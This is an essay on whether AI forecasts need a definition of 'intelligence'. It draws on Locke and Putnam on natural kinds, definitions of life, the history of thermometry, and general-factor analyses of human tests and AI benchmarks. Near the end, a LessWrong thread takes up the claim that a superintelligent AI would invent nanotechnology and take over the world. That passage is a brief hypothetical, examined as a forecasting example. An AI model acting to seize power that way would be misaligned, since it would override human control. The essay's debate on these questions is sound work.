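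William Prior defends Plato differently in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*. On his reading, Plato used "knowledge" to mean a grasp of a thing that includes being able to explain it, so it is no fallacy to say that knowledge requires a definition. This may well answer the charge against Plato, but it doesn't help anyone who objects to forecasts. A person who gives a 30 percent chance to some event in 2035 claims only a belief with some evidence behind it, not knowledge in Plato's sense. Socrates' companions had such beliefs. Burnyeat argues in *Examples in epistemology* that their beliefs about particular cases allow the conversations to proceed sensibly, even though none of them can produce a satisfactory definition.

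Geach thought a discussion could make progress if the parties broadly agreed on examples or on a criterion, but that it was "futile" if they agreed on neither. Burnyeat relaxes this condition slightly, since Socrates can test a definition against whatever examples the other person accepts. People who talk about intelligence mostly meet the condition, because they agree that humans have more of it than mice and that a chess champion is using it. The 2023 argument over whether GPT-4 was an early form of AGI came much closer to failing the condition, because the two sides had neither an uncontested example of AGI nor a shared test.

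### Gold and water before chemistry

John Locke explained how people can talk about a substance without knowing what it is. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he distinguished two kinds of essence. The nominal essence of gold is the set of qualities people recognize it by: it is yellow, has a certain weight, and can be hammered and melted. The real essence is the arrangement of invisibly small parts that gives gold those qualities. Locke compared our knowledge of nature to a countryman's knowledge of the clock at Strasbourg. The countryman sees the hand move and hears the clock strike, but knows nothing of the springs and wheels inside.

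Such a countryman can still predict that the clock will strike at noon. But he would struggle to say what will happen when a spring breaks, or whether another clock that looks the same will run as long without winding.

Locke knew that judging substances by their outward qualities could lead to bad predictions. He wrote that chemists had learned "by sad experience" that one sample of sulphur or antimony might lack qualities they had found in another sample with the same name. The chemists used the names correctly but wrongly expected things that shared a name to share everything else, and better definitions of the words would not have prevented that mistake.

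Locke was too pessimistic when he concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, that no human science of substances was possible because their nominal and real essences always differ. Physicists now know that an atom is gold if its nucleus has 79 protons, and they can explain the metal's color from the behavior of its electrons. Nobody in 1689 could have worked that out by analyzing the definition of gold.

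Locke held that the word "gold" stands for the nominal essence. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that it refers to the substance itself, whatever that turns out to be. As Ayers (1981) summarizes their view, a thing is gold or a tiger because it has the underlying nature common to the kind, which we may not know, rather than because it fits a list of properties. Kripke imagined discovering that gold looks yellow only because of an optical illusion. He thought we would then say that gold had turned out not to be yellow, rather than that there was no gold.

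Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, made the point with Twin Earth, an imagined planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry, and an English speaker on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and sensations about water as a counterpart on Twin Earth. Yet Putnam held that the word "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. So what a word refers to depends partly on the world around the speaker. This view, called externalism, is now widespread among philosophers, one of whom remarks in the New Statesman that "we're all externalists now."

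If Putnam is right, a person can make true or false claims about a thing without being able to say what it is. Someone in 1750 who predicted that a pond would freeze was making a prediction about H₂O. So the lack of a definition is not enough to make "intelligence" meaningless, contrary to what Kruel's harsher respondents suggested.

Putnam pointed out that most speakers can't tell gold from a good imitation and rely on others who can, which he called the division of linguistic labor. This is harder to apply to intelligence, because no expert can settle whether a system is intelligent the way a jeweler can settle whether a ring is gold. The seventy or so definitions that Legg and Hutter collected make this plain.

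The account also works only if there is a common nature for the word to pick out. People used the word "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The word "phlogiston" referred to nothing, although chemists used it for decades with a clear idea of what it was supposed to mean.

### Defining life

Biologists have had a similar problem defining life. In *Defining 'Life'*, Cleland and Chyba (2002) compare trying to define life today to trying to define water before chemists knew about molecules. People could then only list features such as being wet, tasteless and thirst-quenching, and argue about which were essential. The alchemists picked water's power to dissolve things and so called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, or strong water, but it would have been a mistake to predict from that classification that nitric acid quenches thirst.

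All the proposed definitions of life seem to have counterexamples. If life is whatever has a metabolism, it is hard to exclude fire, which takes in fuel and gives off waste. If life is a chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, a mule seems not to be alive, because it can't reproduce. Cleland and Chyba argue that such disputes will continue until biologists have a general theory of living things. A definition such as "water is H₂O" comes at the end of an inquiry and records what scientists discovered.

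In 1976 two Viking spacecraft landed on Mars and looked for life without a theory of what life is. One experiment tested the soil for signs of metabolism. The head of the biology team later wrote that its results, on their own, would almost certainly have counted as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists concluded that unusual soil chemistry had produced the first result. The two tests in effect relied on different definitions of life, one based on metabolism and the other on biochemistry.

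With a shared definition, the team would have known which instrument to give more weight, but the larger problem was ignorance of Mars. They did not know what reactions Martian soil could produce without life, or how much the second instrument could miss. According to later work that Cleland and Chyba cite, that instrument could have overlooked about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

A search for life can use several rough definitions at once, as Viking's did. Some people think we have to agree on one first. Zimmer (2007) quotes a participant in the debate who says that we cannot find life on Mars "because we cannot agree on what life represents". This is partly true, since a spacecraft can carry only a few instruments and somebody has to decide what they should detect. But committing to a single definition too early might mean missing organisms that don't fit it.

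### What if intelligence is unlike water?

The comparison with water may overstate how well we understand intelligence. Primordial Scoop's *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* (2022) objects to the comparison even for life, because scientists understand life much less well than water and do not know whether life on Earth is typical. They probably understand intelligence even less well than life.

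Cleland and Chyba admit that life may not be a natural kind, a category whose members are determined by nature rather than human convention. "Bachelor," for example, is a conventional category. No experiment could show that bachelors are something other than unmarried men, and speakers decide whether the word covers a two-year-old boy. If life is also a conventional category, they say, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice.

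The lack of a precise definition would be less of an obstacle if intelligence is like water or like "bachelor". If it is like water, we can't expect the right definition until we have a theory of it, but we can still refer to it, as people in 1750 referred to water without knowing its chemical composition. If it is like "bachelor", there is no right definition to discover, so a forecaster can choose one and state it.

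Forecasts can go wrong when they assume that a word names a single property from which many others follow. Chemists who know that a liquid is water can predict its boiling point, its density and how it will react with sodium, because these all follow from the same structure, but learning that a man is a bachelor tells us very little else about him. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) borrows an example from the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks us to imagine a single "athletic quotient" that decides who wins every Olympic event. There is no such number, and a champion weightlifter is probably too heavy to be a champion gymnast. People can still forecast next year's best time in the 100 meters without defining athletic ability, but they would be wrong to infer that the fastest sprinter will also win at archery.

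So the forecasts at risk are those that infer one ability from another, much as the chemists expected every sample of antimony to behave alike. Psychologists and AI researchers would need to investigate how far intelligence resembles athletic ability in this respect, because nobody can work that out from the meaning of the word.

### Measuring before defining

Temperature is an encouraging case, because people learned to measure it long before they agreed on what it was. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang traces how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Thermometer makers needed fixed points for their scales, and the boiling point of water was an obvious choice. But in the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc found that water free of dissolved air could be heated well above its usual boiling point without boiling. A committee of the Royal Society recommended placing the thermometer in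 the steam instead, where the temperature was much steadier. Its chairman, Henry Cavendish, believed that heat was the motion of particles, while many of his contemporaries thought it was a fluid, but the advice about steam did not depend on who was right.

A harder problem was which fluid to put in the tube. If a maker marks 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divides the space between them evenly, thermometers with different fluids give different readings in the middle. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one only about 26. To find out which fluid expands evenly as it gets hotter, one would already need a thermometer that gave the true temperatures.

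In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass. Air thermometers did better. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular fluid, and physicists then used it to correct the air thermometers. Chang calls this way of improving on an imperfect starting point epistemic iteration.

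Regnault could assume that different thermometers would usually give the same answer about which of two things was hotter, even when they gave different answers about how much hotter. Water thermometers are an exception, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees. Tests of AI systems give conflicting rankings much more often. One system may do better than another at mathematics but worse at reading a diagram, so researchers can't yet assume that the tests all roughly measure a single quantity.

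Muehlhauser's MIRI essay adds an example from mathematics. People counted and calculated for thousands of years, but according to the physicist Milan Ćirković, whom the essay quotes, they had no proper definition of number in the modern sense until the twentieth century. They also used the square root of minus one for about two hundred years before they could say what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results.

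Mathematicians got into difficulties when they extended familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases. In the eighteenth century they argued about the sum of the endless series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. Grouping the terms one way gives 0, grouping them another way gives 1, and Gottfried Leibniz preferred one half. The argument ended only when nineteenth-century mathematicians defined what it means for an endless series to have a sum. Nobody had needed that definition to add a finite list of numbers. Applying "intelligence" to machines is a similar extension, so a demand for definitions has more force here than when we compare schoolchildren.

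Muehlhauser notes that the engineers who built self-driving cars without an agreed definition still had precise measures of progress, such as accident rates, speed, how often a car got stuck and what share of the time it could drive without help. He concedes that they could see each improvement was in the right direction, but not how much it would contribute in the long run. This matters for forecasting because they could measure their progress without knowing how much work remained.

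Vastola reports that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in a talk that the Wright brothers never needed a precise definition of flying. Their first powered airplane flew in 1903, and by 1905 they were staying in the air for tens of minutes. Skeptics could have said that this was not real flight because birds had far better control, but within about ten years airplanes were playing a major role in a world war. Sohl-Dickstein argued that we similarly don't need to define intelligence to see that AI models are improving. Vastola agrees, but he still wants a working definition because it would help researchers separate the questions they can answer from the merely philosophical ones.

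This is a good argument about recognizing progress, but predicting progress is harder. Wilbur Wright later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. They flew about two years later, and a definition of flight would not have improved his forecast. Measurement changed their prospects. That autumn and winter, the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested model wings of many shapes and found that the published figures they had been using were unreliable.

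### No concept without a measurement

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, known as operationalism, we know what length is if we know how to measure it, and a term with no measuring procedure has no meaning. Boring had defined intelligence in a similar way four years earlier.

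Bridgman had good reason to be strict. Physicists had long assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Albert Einstein asked how anyone would check. He described a procedure using light signals, and it followed that two observers moving relative to each other would get different results, with no fact about which was right. People had used the familiar phrase "at the same time" for centuries without noticing that their understanding of it rested on a mistake about the world.

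Forecasts of "human-level" AI are open to the same suspicion. An IQ test compares a person with other people, and a software benchmark measures how many of a set of programming tasks a system completes. Bridgman would treat what they measure as two separate concepts. On his view, saying that a machine is as intelligent as a human would mean nothing until someone specified a single procedure that applies to both.

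Taken strictly, though, operationalism rules out too much. Bridgman accepted that measuring a length with a ruler and measuring it with a beam of light involve two different concepts. By the same reasoning, when Regnault switched from mercury to air thermometers, he began measuring something different instead of measuring temperature better. It is much more natural to say that both thermometers measured temperature and the air thermometer did it better. Cleland and Chyba make a related point about the Darwinian definition of life. A spacecraft can't wait to see whether something on Mars evolves, but they regard this as a practical drawback and not an objection in principle, since someone may yet find a way to test for it.

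It is hard to dispute a milder version of Bridgman's demand, that people who want others to check their forecast should say how to check it. Bridgman would have asked for nothing more, and they can do this for a particular forecast without saying what intelligence is.

### A clear question that only theory could answer

We can define a question precisely and still have no idea of the answer. Physicists understood what they were asking when they wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on nuclear fusion who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division.

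Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report in 1946, the year after the first test. They compared how fast reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release energy in extremely hot air with how fast electrons would radiate energy away. Most of that radiation would escape because air is so transparent. The reaction could spread only if the gains were larger than the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react together, so they deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Even then, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

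At the most extreme temperatures they considered, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, although no bomb then under consideration could have heated the air that much. They called for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence behind it was thin. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, James Conant, a senior official at the first test, saw a flash so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

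### Four combinations

These examples suggest that having a definition and understanding the thing can vary independently. All four combinations occur:

| | Understood well enough to predict | Not understood well enough to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed definition** | Eclipses | The price of a company's shares a year from now; nuclear ignition of the atmosphere, before the calculation |
| **No agreed definition** | Sums with whole numbers, before the twentieth century | Life on Mars in 1976 |

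Astronomers can define an eclipse exactly and predict one decades ahead to within seconds. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses more than two thousand years ago without knowing how the sun and moon really move, because they had noticed that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years. So "understood" in the table can mean that people have a theory or merely that they have found a reliable pattern. A pattern is often enough while conditions stay the same, but predicting something without precedent, such as the first nuclear explosion, requires a theory.

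A share price is defined to the cent, yet thousands of professionals try to predict it with little success. A merchant in 1500 had no acceptable definition of number but could say exactly how many coins he would have left after paying his debts. In both cases, the quality of the prediction depends on how well people understand the thing, not on whether they can define it. The definition matters afterwards, when people have to decide whether the prediction came true. Anyone can look up a share price, but scientists spent years arguing about what the Viking landers had found when they tested for life on Mars.

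We can know enough about a technology to answer some questions about it but not others. An engineer in 2013 could predict fairly well how a self-driving car would cope with an empty highway in good weather, but not when such cars would manage in snow. Similarly, AI developers can often predict how much a model's average error in predicting text will fall if they train it with ten times as much computing power. That error has an exact definition and follows a regular pattern. It is harder to predict what a machine far more capable than any human would do.

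Agreeing on a definition of superintelligence would make that question precise, but it would still be unanswered. The same was once true of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and it is still true of what share prices will be in the future. Physicists soon answered the ignition question because they already had most of the theory they needed, but economists still can't reliably predict share prices after studying them for more than a century.

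## Does "intelligence" name one real thing?

The comparison with fire works only if the word "intelligence" names something real, and inferring one ability from another also requires that it be a single thing. Psychologists have argued about this for over a century, and AI researchers have recently begun similar analyses of their models.

### What intelligence tests predict

In 1921 a psychology journal asked leading researchers what they meant by intelligence, and the fourteen who replied disagreed. Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to think abstractly, while others named the ability to learn or to adapt. In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked about two dozen experts the same question, and they also disagreed.

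The tests were still useful for prediction. *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (Deary et al., 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children who took reasoning tests at 11 and national school exams at 16. Their general test scores and general exam scores had a correlation of 0.81, after adjustment for measurement error. (A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.) Test scores accounted for 59 percent of the variation in mathematics results, but only 18 percent in art and design.

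Part of this is unsurprising, since reasoning tests and school exams both reward people who can work quickly on paper. Performance at work is less like a test. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put its correlation with general mental ability at 0.51, using data on more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31 because they objected to a statistical adjustment. Employers can compare scores with performance only for people they hired, and if they hired only high scorers, the correlation will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Earlier researchers had therefore adjusted it upward. Sackett and colleagues pointed out that most studies had tested people who already had their jobs and hadn't been selected with that test, so the adjustment was much too large.

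The revision from 0.51 to 0.31 lowers the share of variation in job performance that test scores account for from about 26 percent to about 10 percent. A later analysis by Sackett and others, limited to studies from this century, put the correlation at 0.22. Even a correlation that low can help a company that hires thousands of people, though it predicts any one person's performance poorly. The old estimate was wrong because of who had taken the tests, and an agreed definition of intelligence would not have corrected it.

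### The general factor in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, explained this pattern. *g* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

To extract it, a researcher gives many people several tests and rescales the scores so that each test has the same average and spread. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a close relative, tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each.) If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the component's share of the total variance is

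(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

The largest factor explains 10 percent of the variance in scores on ten unrelated tests, and 55 percent on ten tests that correlate at 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent as typical for people. The general factor also doesn't depend much on which tests a researcher chooses. Krakauer cites a study in which general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

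In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests can correlate even if no single mental power underlies them. Suppose the mind has a thousand unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will then share about half of the abilities they draw on, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a general factor that accounts for 55 percent of the variance, just as in real people, even though the underlying abilities are unrelated. Others have since proposed that abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as they develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which make it easier to reason.

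Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a cause, which is still in dispute. Deary's and Sackett's results depend only on the regularity. Whether *g* is a cause would matter to someone who wanted to raise a person's intelligence or build an intelligent machine.

The general factor also describes only how people differ. Nearly every adult can recognize a face and follow a conversation, and an ability that everybody has to the same degree contributes nothing to *g*, however important it is.

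An IQ score is a ranking too. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 195 would correspond to about one person in eight billion, which is roughly the world's population. An IQ of 10,000 has no meaning as a ranking, though someone who predicts that a machine will have one may mean that it will be extraordinarily capable.

### The general factor in AI models

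Several researchers have repeated the exercise by testing AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, instead of giving people mental tests. They usually find a stronger general factor than in people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70 percent.

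Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, got 79.4 percent across twelve benchmarks, using a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve, and the leaderboard lists some models more than once, at different settings. The lowest figure, about half, comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's collection of scores had more gaps, and the group had to estimate the missing ones.

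Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went a step further and placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. They then had a computer find the values that best fitted 1,324 actual scores. The early GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23 percent and GPT-5 about 88 percent.

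One number per model fits benchmark scores surprisingly well, accounting for an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Because the scale was built from those scores, a test on later models is more informative. Extending the trend up to September 2024 by a year gave a forecast that was slightly too low, probably because developers had just introduced models that reason at length before answering.

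Still, Ho and colleagues write that a single number obviously cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. They also say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 would mean. They predict that models will reach 4.4 on their scale by late 2028, but a forecaster cannot learn from that prediction what such a model could do to a company or a country.

### Why the scores rise together

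In a sample of children aged 4 to 14, vocabulary scores and height would correlate strongly, because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, later AI models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate when the sample includes models from several years.

Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark to see how much of the general factor comes from it. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 percent to 77. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. In Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the dominant factor looks like little more than a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable weights.

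These adjustments weaken the general factor but do not remove it. They may also subtract too much, since later models really are more capable, as Zhu points out. That improvement over time is exactly what a forecaster wants to predict.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to break up. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks in models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent in models from late 2024 onward. I put little weight on this because the later group contains only four models. He also reports that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of hidden specialization. But with five benchmarks of roughly equal weight, removing the general factor would produce an average of about −0.25 even without specialization. The better evidence is that competition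 mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated, as did grade-school arithmetic and programming.

A forecaster would most like to know why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines how well a model does tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate and all improve because customers want them all and developers invest in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but forecasts would differ. In the deep world, progress in mathematics is evidence of coming progress in management, while in the contingent world it is evidence only that developers can improve what they work on, and tasks they neglect might hardly improve.

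Some evidence supports the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, the largest component after the general one separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. These models were good at long computer tasks and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known interest in programming. The component was only borderline statistically significant, but Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that the lead in software persists in recent models, while the gap in mathematics may be closing.

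Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. Using three factors gave slightly better predictions than using one, at least with the statistical methods that worked best overall, so a single score leaves out a little information.

Epoch AI suggests testing this more directly by giving models an unusual task that developers have not trained for and seeing whether the general factor predicts the results. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this when they adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, as one would expect in the deep world. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average, even though psychologists have used such puzzles since the 1930s to measure general reasoning in people.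 Ten models are too few to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

### Jaggedness

AI researchers use the word "jaggedness" to describe how AI systems can be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements of it. The paper points out that AI models have helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, yet can fail at tasks that people find simple. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

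The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the five models' average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer all four variants correctly on every try. Each of the five solved at least one variant in every family at least once. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

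Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. But the questions show that even the best models still fail in this way, and that a model may get a question right once without doing so reliably.

Other vision tests show a similar pattern. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that no model leads on every visual ability. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, eight models had each attempted 2,876 items three times. For 16 percent of the items, including more than half of the counting items, all 24 attempts failed.

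Models can be this uneven even when one factor accounts for most of the variation in their scores, because a factor analysis compares models with one another after rescaling every benchmark to the same average. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 99 percent in mathematics and 40, 50 and 59 percent at counting mugs. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation, even though all three models are far worse at counting. The rescaling hides a weakness that all models share, just as *g* in people leaves out whatever everyone can do equally well.

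Real systems seem to be roughly like this. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares AI systems on eight kinds of ability and finds that their relative strengths and weaknesses are much the same, though their overall levels differ. Their strongest abilities include language and knowledge of facts, and their weakest include planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects.

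A general score can help predict which of two models will do better on a new benchmark, but it is a poor guide to when either will match people, because a model will match them on different abilities at different times. This is why *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with people on ten faculties separately.

Jaggedness may not last. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) attributes it to gaps in the training data. People leave a record of what they wrote and did, but much of what their brains did to produce it is hard to infer from that record. On this account, developers could make the systems' abilities more even by collecting data about those brain processes. If the cause is instead how the systems work, the odd failures will continue even as average performance rises.

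### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Like Bundy, he objected to the idea that intelligence is a single ladder on which AI is about to climb past us. Evolution has no such ladder. A squirrel, for example, can remember for months where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly instead described many kinds of thinking, which each animal or machine combines in its own way. He added that engineers always face trade-offs, so no machine will be best at everything.

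Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the argument more carefully. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone would have to list every type of task, weight each one, and add up the results. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would produce a quite different score, and no fact about the world would show which was right.

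They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising mistakes in others. They conclude that a high IQ test score does not show that a machine has the broad abilities that might go with such a score in a person, and that a ridiculous mistake does not show that a machine is generally stupid, just as optical illusions don't show that people are.

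This is good advice, and it counts against many casual forecasts in both directions. It less clearly rules out a useful scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single number loses more information the more weakly different abilities correlate. The correlations are strong for the benchmarks researchers use. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings from any two benchmarks, and 0.68 when the benchmarks belong to different categories, such as mathematics and coding. The spread of release dates raises these figures, though. Benchmarks also cover a small and biased sample of possible tasks, and few involve grasping an object or responding to somebody's mood.

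Kevin Kelly's conclusion that superintelligence is meaningless goes too far. If one car is both faster and cheaper to run than another, a buyer who cares only about those two things can call it better without deciding how much each matters. Similarly, a machine that did better than people at every mental task would be smarter than people, however the tasks were weighted. At present, people and AI systems are each better at some tasks, so which is smarter depends on the weights. That makes "human level" a poor target for a forecast.

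His point about trade-offs has some force, since a developer with a fixed budget cannot improve everything. But budgets have grown, and the developers of general-purpose models have so far raised most benchmark scores together. They could also combine several specialized systems into one.

### What humans have over chimpanzees

Humans do not beat chimpanzees at every mental task. In a 2007 Japanese experiment, numerals flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second, and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu remembered their positions better than university students did. Later studies found that, with practice, people could match him. But nobody thinks the future of either species depends on this skill.

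Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of difference when they defend the word "intelligence". In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they observe that human abilities put the fate of the planet in our hands rather than the chimpanzees'. That is true even if no scale ranks the two species on everything. We can tell which species has more power by observing that chimpanzees survive largely where people let them.

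They also argue that intelligence involves something general. Humans build particle accelerators, develop drugs, farm, write novels and run military campaigns, while mice and chimpanzees do none of these. Evolution cannot have given us a separate faculty for particle physics, because our ancestors never did any. Some more widely useful ability must have made particle physics possible.

I find this convincing, but "something general" need not be one thing. It could be a combination of language, patience, skill at copying others and a good memory. It also doesn't belong only to individuals. A person who grew up without other people would not invent farming, let alone a particle accelerator, and for most of our species' history, people with brains much like ours did not farm. Much of the difference comes from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on.

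Language models learn from most of what humanity has written, so they start with much of its accumulated knowledge. But since we don't know which combination of abilities gave humans their advantage, we can't be sure of forecasts that a machine with some of them will gain a similar advantage over us. A system that is brilliant at research but unreliable at reading a picture may be powerful enough to transform the world, or its weaknesses may hold it back. That depends on which abilities a particular plan requires, which a general score doesn't measure.

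### Did General Lee win because he was intelligent?

In the LessWrong post *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu complains that people use "intelligence" as if it explained something. The post closely imitates an essay by Yudkowsky that makes the same complaint about "emergence". XiXiDu takes the claim that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world, then deletes the words about intelligence. The claim is still that an AI will do both, and we know just as little about how, or whether, it could.

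A reader called Yvain replied with the example of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. If somebody says that Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, we learn that he did not win them through larger numbers, better weapons or luck. Similarly, if somebody says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we learn that it did not win because of a head start. Neither explanation goes very deep, since we could still ask about Lee's brain or the cheetah's muscles, but we don't always need to.

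Another reader asked how anyone could tell intelligence from luck. If sixteen equally good generals each fight four even battles, we should expect one of them to win all four, and he will probably have an impressive explanation for his success. Yvain answered that if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, four wins would mean a 93 percent chance of skill. That is roughly right, but the result depends heavily on the starting odds, as the other reader suspected. If only one general in a hundred is good enough to win every even battle, a general who wins four in a row has a 14 percent chance of being that good.

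Yvain suggested looking for other evidence of Lee's intelligence, such as his grades at the military academy, whether he was good at chess, and what other generals thought of his tactics. If our only reason for calling Lee intelligent is that he won, his intelligence cannot explain why he won. Independent evidence would help us predict his next battle, provided that the ability behind good grades and good chess also helps in war. With AI, benchmark scores take the place of the grades, and it remains uncertain whether they predict success at something very different.

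The skeptical reader doubted that skills carry over so well from one field to another. Yvain replied that when the gap in intelligence is very large, as between dogs and humans, it shows in every field. A dog would be a terrible general, even with a classic book on war to learn from, and it would also be terrible at chess, mathematics and politics. Yvain expected the pattern to continue above the human level, so that a sufficiently intelligent machine would beat us at all of these as easily as we beat dogs. XiXiDu disagreed, arguing that raw power and luck decide many battles. Lee's career supports both of them to some extent. He won several battles against larger armies, but he lost the war to an enemy with far more men and factories.

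The skeptical reader also wondered how far it is possible to surpass human performance. Researchers proved by computer in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. A person who could look up the right moves would therefore draw against any superintelligence. If much of life were like checkers, and people already played it nearly perfectly, extra intelligence would bring little advantage. People are clearly not near the limit in chess or mathematics, where machines have gone well beyond what people had achieved. Nobody knows where the limit lies in war, business or persuasion, and it may be different in each.

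## Can the forecasts be stated without the word?

A forecaster who doubts that "intelligence" names one thing can stop using the word. Muehlhauser recommended this in his 2011 essay for Intelligence Explosion. He took the method from Taboo, a party game in which a player must get a partner to say "baseball" without using "bat", "hit", "pitch" and other obvious words. A forecaster who can't use "intelligence" has to describe what the machine will do.

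The essay opens with an exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had argued on a panel that no machine could be intelligent, because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky asked whether that would still apply to a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and put a shell around a star to collect its energy. Lanier could still have refused to call the program intelligent, but his refusal would not have been a reason to think that nobody will build it.

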